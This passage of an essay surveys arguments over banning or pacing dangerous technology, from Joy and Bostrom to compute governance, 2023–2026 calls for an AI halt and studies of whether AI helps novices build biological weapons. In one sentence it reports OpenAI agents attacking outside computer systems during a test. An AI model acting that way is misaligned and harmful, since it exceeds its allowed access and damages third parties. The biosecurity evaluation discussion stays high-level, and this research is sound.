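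For years Yudkowsky drew only the first conclusion. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". He later changed his mind about what to ask of everyone else, and in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) he called for the world to shut AI development down, a kind of strategy he had once called impossible.

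### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom returned to Joy's fear in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thought they had avoided a black one so far through luck rather than care.

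Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". Luckily, a nuclear bomb needs fissile material. Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to release nuclear energy with common materials and simple equipment, so that one person could destroy a city. Most people would never use such a weapon, but in a population of billions a few would, and he doubted that civilisation could survive them.

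This is KMD, except that Bostrom assumes the materials are easy to get. Joy predicted that three particular technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals, while Bostrom claimed only that some future technology might. His claim is easier to defend but less useful to a government that has to decide which research to stop. The thought experiment also does not show that AI is an easy nuke. A system that costs billions to develop is an easy nuke only if somebody can copy it, run it cheaply and use it to kill on a large scale.

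The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he meant something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He called the world's present condition "semi-anarchic" because states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any outcome will appeal to somebody.

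Bostrom still thought that a general halt to technology was neither realistic nor desirable, though he accepted that people might hold back particular dangerous technologies. He thought the most promising defence against easy nukes was preventive policing strong enough to stop almost anybody before they acted. In an extreme version he sketched, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would check the recordings for forbidden activity and alert human officers. He called the device, with heavy irony, a "freedom tag". He did not recommend introducing it now, and he recognised that it could support a tyranny, but he argued that a world that drew a black ball might have to accept something like it. Joy had admitted in 2000 that relinquishment would reduce privacy but had not said by how much, whereas Bostrom described how great the loss might be.

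This complicates his earlier case against bans. In 2002 he had said that a watertight ban was exceedingly difficult in a world with limited surveillance, and had recommended promoting surveillance technology, partly because it would help enforce regulation. A world that could stop every individual from using an easy nuke could probably also stop people from developing one. On this account, bans fail because people are unwilling to accept the enforcement they require, and with good reason, since that enforcement could itself be a disaster.

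### What these writers owed to the exchange of 2000

There is direct evidence that AI risk writers knew of the exchange. Bostrom thanked Joy for discussions and Freitas for comments, and noted that the controversy over Joy's *Wired* essay had drawn attention to some of the dangers on his list. He presented an early version of his paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. The Singularity Institute named Joy when it explained why it did not rely on a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited three participants in the dispute.

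But the main argument was older. Vernor Vinge applied it to AI in 1993, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because automation offered such a compelling competitive advantage. He thought that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Drexler had said much the same about nanotechnology in 1986. He proposed building defences before anyone could build a dangerous replicator, an approach later called differential technological development.

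Judging by his references, Bostrom could also have reached his conclusion about bans without Joy's work. He cited Drexler, not Joy, when he wrote that nanotechnology would be hard to regulate because it needs no rare isotopes or large, easily identifiable plants. His bibliography also included Vinge's paper.

The case for influence on Yudkowsky is weaker still. Joy is not among the 13 people he thanked for comments, and he wrote that on the global risks of AI "there are no existing major works to cite". He must have meant technical works, since Joy's essay was famous, but the remark suggests he did not consider the essay a serious treatment of the subject. His reasons for pessimism about bans came from his theory of how an AI might improve itself, which has no counterpart in the replies to Joy.

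Joy contributed a single argument about materials and knowledge that covered intelligent machines, engineered germs and nanotechnology, and he proposed a specific remedy that others could reject. The replies supplied the terms "broad" and "fine-grained" relinquishment, which Sotala and Yampolskiy were still using more than a decade later. AI risk writers inherited a short argument for dismissing a ban, and few of them checked whether its assumption about materials held for AI. In the 2012 LessWrong discussion, a reader who asked for detailed treatments of broad relinquishment from any point of view could name only Joy's essay and a book by McKibben.

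## Advocates of halting AI: advanced systems need chips that can be tracked

Joy thought that intelligent machines would need neither rare materials nor large plants, and most early AI risk writers agreed. People who want to halt AI today agree that it matters whether AI needs such things, but they argue that it does. Developers train the most capable systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and nearly all of those chips come from a few factories, so governments can count them much as they count centrifuges. On this view, AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to KMD, at least until somebody finishes training a dangerous system.

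### Berglas and Branwen on chip factories

The computer scientist Anthony Berglas made this argument between 2009 and 2012, when people who worried about AI mostly thought it depended on clever programming. Berglas partly agreed. In a passage that the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen quotes in *Slowing Moore's Law*, he compared stopping AI programmers to stopping the spread of knowledge, since a small team anywhere might take the last step. But nobody can make a powerful new processor in a garage, so he proposed a ban on building faster chips. He cited the control of nuclear fuel as a precedent, writing that making a bomb is relatively easy for anyone who has the fuel, but making the fuel is much harder, and "that is why we are alive today".

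Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Berglas also wanted to destroy existing processors, because he expected computers to match the human brain very soon. A ban on new chips achieves little if the chips that people already own are powerful enough, so it has to come early or include confiscation. Sotala and Yampolskiy add in a footnote that Berglas later told them he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively, or prevent AGI in any other way. The footnote does not give his reasons.

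Branwen noticed the same weak point before reading Berglas, but was asking whether governments could slow Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to hold about twice as many transistors every two years. The aim was mainly to delay brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer. Emulation would need enormous computing power, whereas AGI might need only better software, so Branwen expected a limit on chips to make it more likely that AGI would come first. The essay is about whether such a limit is feasible, and Branwen declined to argue that it was desirable.

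Strong evidence supported Branwen's conclusion that states could regulate chip factories if they wanted to. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. About 20 could make chips of an older generation, but only five could make the newest. The cost of a leading factory had risen from 1.5 billion dollars in 1998 to 5 billion in 2010. Branwen argued that researchers might go on making discoveries, but their knowledge would be "sterile" without factories to apply it. This is nearly the reverse of Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough.

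Branwen also considered whether regulation would scatter production among small, hidden factories. Large factories make chips so much more cheaply that scattering production would raise prices and slow progress, "exactly as intended". Branwen answered the objection that nothing had stopped Moore's law in 60 years by saying that no government had tried, and that several had subsidised it. Branwen was more pessimistic about politics, and doubted that China would accept such an agreement, partly because its leaders might feel entitled to do anything the West had done during its own development.

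### How chips compare with fissile material

Since about 2012, AI has come to depend on hardware far more than Branwen or the Singularity Institute expected. Developers found that the chips used for video-game graphics could train much larger neural networks, and that performance improved fairly predictably as they added computing power, or compute. The 19 researchers who wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), several of them at OpenAI, did not call for a halt and disagreed about which controls would be desirable. They compared compute with uranium and argued that it is the easiest input for governments to regulate because it can be detected, measured and withheld, and because a few companies dominate its supply chain.

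Large training projects are detectable because of their size. According to the paper, a leading cluster of chips used up to dozens of megawatts of electricity, as much as tens of thousands of American households. It sat in a building that might cover several football fields, and the owner needed permits and a power supply. Only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Enrichment plants are also hard to hide, but uranium gives off radiation and chips do not, so customs officers will find smuggled chips harder to detect. Satellite photographs of a data centre also don't show what its chips are computing.

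Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm, and the American government failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Many developers rent chips over the internet, so the owner of a data centre can disconnect them in moments. In that respect chips are easier to control than uranium, which a government has to find before it can recover it from a thief.

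Both materials can also be measured. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and from a country's equipment they can estimate its "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to make enough for one weapon. Chip inspectors could calculate the largest system that anyone could have trained on a set of chips by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, told developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But while physics determines roughly how much fissile material a bomb needs, nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI system needs, and the amount needed for any given level of ability falls as algorithms improve.

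Chips compare best on supply, because a few companies dominate it. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The American company Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing the graphics chips that data centres use. By contrast, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items restricted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. The advantage may not last. American export controls on chips have led to smuggling and give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, though Sastry and colleagues thought that would be incredibly difficult.

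An international registry could record each AI chip and its owner, starting at the factory. Companies that rent out chips would report customers who buy enough computing time to train a large model. For the riskiest projects, several parties might have to approve a training run before the chips would carry it out. Some of these measures need only paperwork, but others depend on hardware that engineers have yet to develop.

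### Lawful uses and copied models

Uranium has few important uses, and a government can control it without interfering with the people who use nuclear electricity, but chips have many lawful uses. The chips that might train a dangerous system can also run a chatbot, search for new drugs or forecast the weather, so an inspector has to know something about the computation as well as the machine. The inspectors Joy proposed would have had the same problem in biotechnology companies, and chip inspectors would meet the same objections about privacy and trade secrets.

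Sastry and colleagues would reduce the intrusion by leaving ordinary computers alone. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They also hope that chips could one day report only whether a computation complied with the rules. Nuclear negotiators have already developed "information barriers" that let an inspector confirm facts about a warhead without learning its design. Even so, whoever ran such a system would have great power over an important resource, and the paper lists concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute.

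A harder problem is that people can copy a trained model. Someone who steals the design of an atomic bomb still needs fissile material, but someone who gets a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can skip the expensive training stage and run the model with far less compute. Sastry and colleagues admit that nuclear control has no obvious parallel to the release of weights, so their case depends heavily on how quickly AI capabilities spread and become cheaper. They suggest that control over compute may influence when people get a capability, and who gets it first, more than whether they get it. That is closer to Bostrom's differential technological development than to a permanent ban.

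Some dangerous systems may also be too small for such controls to catch. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, under a hundredth of GPT-4's total. Many university laboratories could train a model of that size. The American order of 2023 set a lower reporting threshold, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological data, because they might help somebody design a weapon. The argument from chips is therefore weaker for models that might help somebody engineer the diseases Joy and Kurzweil both feared than for large general-purpose systems.

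### Calls for a halt, 2022 to 2025

In December 2022 Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She asked why people who feared that AI might kill everyone so rarely considered slowing its development. She pointed out that societies had slowed or given up other valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear power. She also doubted that AI was an ordinary arms race, since a country gains nothing by being first to build AI that destroys it. Grace proposed no particular ban, so she did not have to explain how one would be verified, but she reopened a question that most writers on AI risk had treated as settled.

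The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter three months later. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, although they asked for regulators who would track large pools of computing power.

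Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In his *TIME* article of March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the compute that anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He wanted states to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. Bostrom had been prepared to go to war over assemblers in 2002, but Yudkowsky could specify the physical target of an attack.

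In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, the ban would be lifted only once there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably. Hunt wanted Britain to lead the effort. The statement contains nothing about verification. The ban would cover a result that nobody has yet achieved, so inspectors would need some other sign that a project was heading towards it.

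Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute supplied the missing detail a few weeks later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI. It would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors would track chips and check what they were computing. The treaty would also forbid some research, including research on more efficient training methods, because better algorithms would let people build more capable systems under the same limit.

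In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, Aaron Scher compared it with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy ozone. He claimed only that governments had done similar things "to some extent", and warned his audience not to think of the plan as normal. His caution is justified, because the nuclear treaty, which relies more than the others on tracking a scarce material, still allows five countries to keep their weapons.

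### Pacing in 2026

In 2026 the people who build AI joined the argument. Most of them asked for "pacing" rather than a halt, which means slowing the development of AI capabilities to gain time for precautions. According to the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should We Pace AI Self-Improvement?*, the main dispute by August was over whether to limit the use of AI to design better AI.

Anthropic, a leading AI company, had raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in the middle of the year. In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, it concluded that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. Scientific American reported that some researchers were wary because the company had filed to sell shares to the public days earlier. One person quoted in the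 article predicted that Elon Musk, whose company also develops AI, "would never slow down".

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the American government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not propose a ban or a method of verification, because they argued that the tools for either did not yet exist.

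In January 2026, Amodei complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By September he wanted a slowdown himself, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test. He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared learning from those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

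Under his plan, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would check that they had done so, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Democratic countries would then agree on common limits and try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. This form of verification relies more on people than on chips, and it works only at companies that let the evaluators in.

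Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation in November. He wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. But he called stopping or pausing AI altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

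Amodei's first reason is hard to reconcile with his support for export controls on chips. If the United States can keep enough chips from China to hold it back, then chips can be controlled, and a treaty could rely on that too. He could reply that export controls need only delay a rival, while a general pause has to hold everywhere and needs China's consent. That distinction is fair, but it implies that the obstacle to a pause is political, whereas the early AI risk writers thought it was the nature of software.

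Amodei's opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the plan. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, as Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* after the September essay. Karpf concluded instead that governments should not leave the industry to regulate itself.

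Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as regulatory capture. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and AI companies to stay liable for harm even when they had obeyed the rules. Two of his main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, had also responded favourably in September, despite the prediction about Musk, though praising a slowdown is easier than joining one. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's safety standards were still "woefully inadequate". But the charge of capture is about motives, and a self-interested company may still propose a limit that works.

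### Whether chip controls answer the underground argument

Kurzweil and Merkle had argued that a ban leaves the work to people who ignore it. Sastry and colleagues worry in a footnote that rules against sharing data or algorithms would have a similar effect, holding back law-abiding and domestic developers but not law-breakers or foreigners. They see this as a reason to control chips, since law-breakers still need chips to train their models.

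A rough calculation shows how Merkle's 0.01 per cent would fare under chip controls. Suppose that the world has ten million AI chips as fast as the H100, that inspectors can account for 99.99 per cent of them, and that one group has hidden the other 1,000. If the chips run at the speed Sastry and colleagues assume, the group would need about two years to repeat the training of GPT-4 and nearly 11 years for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. People who evaded a ban on chips would therefore fall years behind, unless they could steal a finished model or find a much more efficient way to train one.

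Yudkowsky addressed a different version of the argument, that the work would move to another country. He called for immediate international agreements, backed by force, to prevent this. The superintelligence statement does not address either version. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote only about competition, saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is close to Drexler's argument of 1986. He also repeats the argument from defence, since he expects well-made AI to be among the best protections against AI that others build carelessly.

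Scher and colleagues give the most complete answer, which depends partly on the ban on research. At 30 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100 chips would take between six and seven years to reach the treaty's limit on training, so small hidden clusters would matter little as long as training methods stayed the same, which the research ban is meant to ensure. But much research on training methods needs few chips, and researchers can share their results as easily as any other idea. Inspectors who tried to stop them would be looking for forbidden knowledge, as Joy's would have been, and tracking chips would do little to help.

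## Is knowledge alone enough to cause mass destruction?

Much of what scientists know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and by working with others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Surgeons, for example, cannot learn to operate from a textbook alone. Joy thought of knowledge as something anyone can copy, but if mass destruction also requires tacit knowledge, a small group could download every relevant paper and still fail, and KMD would be a smaller danger than he supposed.

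### Nuclear weapons: the design and the bomb

In May 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began paying three physicists to design one. They had just finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They had basic computing and technical support but could use only unclassified information. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know how easily another country could become a nuclear power. The experiment ended in April 1967, after three person-years of work. According to a heavily redacted summary later released by the government, the laboratory's own experts apparently found the design credible.

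Secrecy had evidently not kept the essential information out of reach. Researchers quoted in BioPharma-Reporter's *Transparency versus security* (2022) note that an American law of 1946 made all information on nuclear weapons "restricted data" until officials declassified it. Yet eighteen years later, three beginners could start work from public information. The result supports Joy's contrast, since the physicists mainly lacked fissile material. But the test was incomplete, because they produced a credible design without having to build anything. It doesn't show whether they could have made a working weapon, even if they had been given the plutonium.

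The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi thought this practical side mattered a great deal. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they interviewed American weapon designers, who relied on judgement picked up over years of working beside older colleagues. They pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain both had detailed information about the American plutonium bomb and still took longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it. They concluded that nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented" if designers stopped work and trained no successors, and that anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to do much of the inventing again.

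The comparison of timetables is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet and British programmes had to build reactors and make plutonium before they could test anything. A clearer example comes from 2009, when the US Government Accountability Office reported that the country's nuclear weapons agency had forgotten how to make a classified material it needed for refurbishing old warheads. This happened because the agency had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. The agency recovered the process after a delay, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

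Both findings can be right, because a crude bomb takes less skill than a sophisticated one. A terrorist group would be content with a crude bomb, so preventing nuclear terrorism depends more on guarding fissile material than on the scarcity of skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument counts against Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough. But skills fade when people stop practising them, even if the documents survive, so the argument also makes relinquishment look more feasible, a point Joy never used.

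### Biological weapons: money, trained staff and failure

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is probably the closest real case to the small group Joy feared. It had thousands of followers, a lot of money and members with scientific training. The physicist Michael Nielsen recalls in his essay *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) that the cult wanted weapons that would kill nearly all humans. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but these attacks caused no known deaths, and the anthrax strain it used was harmless. In March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. But the cult had built its own chemical plant, the kind of large-scale activity that Joy associated with the older weapons.

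People who doubt Joy's premise infer from Aum Shinrikyo's failure that money, motive and scientific training are not enough to produce a biological weapon. But one cult, working in haste and in secret, is weak evidence for such a general claim. The case is also harder to interpret because the cult used a harmless strain of anthrax, which no amount of skill would have made deadly.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, found the same pattern in programmes with far greater resources. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) covers the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programmes as well as Aum's. She describes developing biological weapons as slow and expensive, with results that rarely met expectations however much a government spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so a programme depends on specialists who have learned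 to work together. Poor management or political interference can easily undo that cooperation, and secrecy keeps apart the people who most need to learn from one another. One Soviet plant received another laboratory's instructions and some of the people who had developed them, but still needed years to repeat the work.

Her evidence is strong about the kind of weapon armies want, one they can produce in quantity, store and rely on. Joy was worried about weapons that copy themselves, as a contagious disease does. Whoever released such a disease would need less of it than an army would, and could accept a less reliable weapon. None of the programmes and groups in her book is known to have started an epidemic on purpose, so their histories do not directly test that possibility. Japan's army deliberately caused outbreaks of plague in Chinese cities in 1940 and 1941, but it had a large state programme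 behind it.

An individual may have succeeded once on a small scale, in 2001, when anthrax mailed to American journalists and senators killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory who had worked on anthrax for many years, although a later scientific review found the genetic evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested. If the FBI was right, one person carried out the attack alone, but that person already had the training, the equipment and the anthrax.

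Those who think that the barrier is falling point to advances in biology since Joy wrote. Synthetic DNA cost several dollars per letter around 2000 and now costs roughly ten cents or less. American researchers made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002. Researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, to the dismay of Joy and Kurzweil, and in 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox. They argue that a published genome can partly replace a scarce sample, so viruses are becoming less like uranium.

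Sceptics reply that experienced virologists did all of this work in well-equipped laboratories, and that cheaper DNA doesn't give anyone the skill to use it. Revill and Jefferson, who studied how tacit knowledge bears on biological weapons, take a middle position. They argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge as a barrier. An online video, for instance, can show a hand movement that a written method leaves out.

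### A trial with 153 novices

AI models might lower the barrier much further, because a beginner can question them as a student questions a supervisor. Before 2026, the few public studies that had tested this with real laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. The research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

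The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a stock that included irrelevant ones. The AI companies' automatic filters for dangerous biology were switched off, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than for ordinary users. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

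Only four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. More AI users succeeded at growing human cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also reached that goal about six days sooner, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When all the tasks were pooled, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with plausible values from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

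Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 AI models did not substantially help novices complete complex laboratory work, but gave them a modest advantage. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect" and says the result surprised many experts. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of participants with AI and 12 per cent of those without it would finish the core tasks.

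So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial was also easier than real life in some ways, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate steps. But it may have understated what AI can do, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

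Two of the findings are relevant to tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn things from watching somebody work that they don't learn from text. And more than half of the people without AI learned to keep human cells alive, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Experts may describe some skills as tacit only because nobody had asked beginners to learn them alone.

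### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the RAND Corporation went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined one task in which participants had to plan an experiment on a computer and then carry it out by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had tried a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 41 per cent succeeded, and the models had often given the others incorrect advice.

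This changes the meaning of the trial, because advice about which materials to use is ordinary knowledge that can be written down, and a better model can supply it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They do not claim that 41 per cent of all novices would now succeed, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been the most skilled with their hands. Even with good advice, 17 of the 29 failed.

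Other SecureBio scientists think that people rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object to treating tacit knowledge as a single obstacle. They distinguish muscle memory, expert judgement that could in principle be written down, and knowledge that exists only in a team. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques under supervision, or weeks alone, weeks to months to carry out a whole procedure reliably, and years to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They argue that causing serious harm may require only the easier skills, but outsiders cannot readily check this claim because the supporting detail would be dangerous to publish.

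They have good evidence that the easier skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer organisms. But most of those people had teachers. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and not "from reading the entire internet", which is roughly how AI models are trained. The graduation figures are therefore better evidence of how many people already have the skills than of how quickly someone could learn them in secret.

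### What AI adds to a trained person

AI clearly helps novices with computer-based biology tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts, who had no AI, on three of the four tests with expert scores. But average accuracy rose only from about 5 to 17 per cent, a smaller gain than the multiple suggests, according to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*. The models often scored higher when they worked alone, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them well.

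Advice during an experiment is closer to what a mentor provides. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, states that every leading model the institute tests now gives better advice than human experts on experiments that have gone wrong. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts at answering such questions from photographs. Recognising by sight that a culture has gone bad is a standard example of tacit knowledge, so this is the most direct evidence that AI can supply some of it. The institute adds that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for this, and Hong and colleagues found no relationship between use and success in the only task where enough people succeeded to test for one.

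Expert judgement has been harder to reproduce. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research decisions and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which the testers based on what each laboratory decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed, but they rarely used it to choose the right experiment. Laboratories do not always make the best decision, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable.

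Working scientists report a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The newest models do not seem to have changed this suddenly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's latest model "highly capable" in biology, with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump.

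AI therefore supplies much of the written knowledge that a beginner lacks and some of the advice that a mentor would give, but it does not yet do the physical laboratory work, though machines might eventually. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents already carry out some biological design work by themselves, and automated laboratory work may follow. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reports that OpenAI has begun to commission tests, using harmless organisms, of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow its models can complete alone. But an automated laboratory is a physical facility whose owner can refuse customers, so it would bring back something like the materials barrier that Joy thought was disappearing.

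It may be a mistake to concentrate on novices. Trained biologists already have most of the manual skill, and GovAI notes that AI agents let experts try out far more designs than before. In a trial Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote much better plans for a hypothetical biological catastrophe with AI than without it, though none of the plans was fully workable. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". No public trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in a physical laboratory. If it helps them more than it helps novices, the danger Joy described is real but comes from a smaller group than he thought, though still a great many people.

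### The self-replicating machines

Nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines that Joy feared. In 2006 the National Academies' feasibility study, which Congress had ordered, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing might achieve, and recommended experiments. Chemists have since learned to fold DNA into shapes and simple devices, and in 2016 three chemists won a Nobel Prize for molecular machines. Doctors have injected billions of doses of vaccine carried in fatty particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. None of these can gather raw materials and copy itself. In 2000 Brown and Duguid expected even useful nanoscale devices to be decades away, and they judged the timing better than Joy did.

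Joy forecast a millionfold gain in computing power by 2030 because he expected molecular electronics to take over once ordinary chips reached their limits. Molecular electronics never replaced silicon, but the computing power available for AI has still grown by about as much as he predicted. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, on sale since 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> of the simple calculations used in AI each second, while a fast personal computer of 2000 could do very roughly 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second. The ratio is about a million, although the two kinds of calculation differ in precision.

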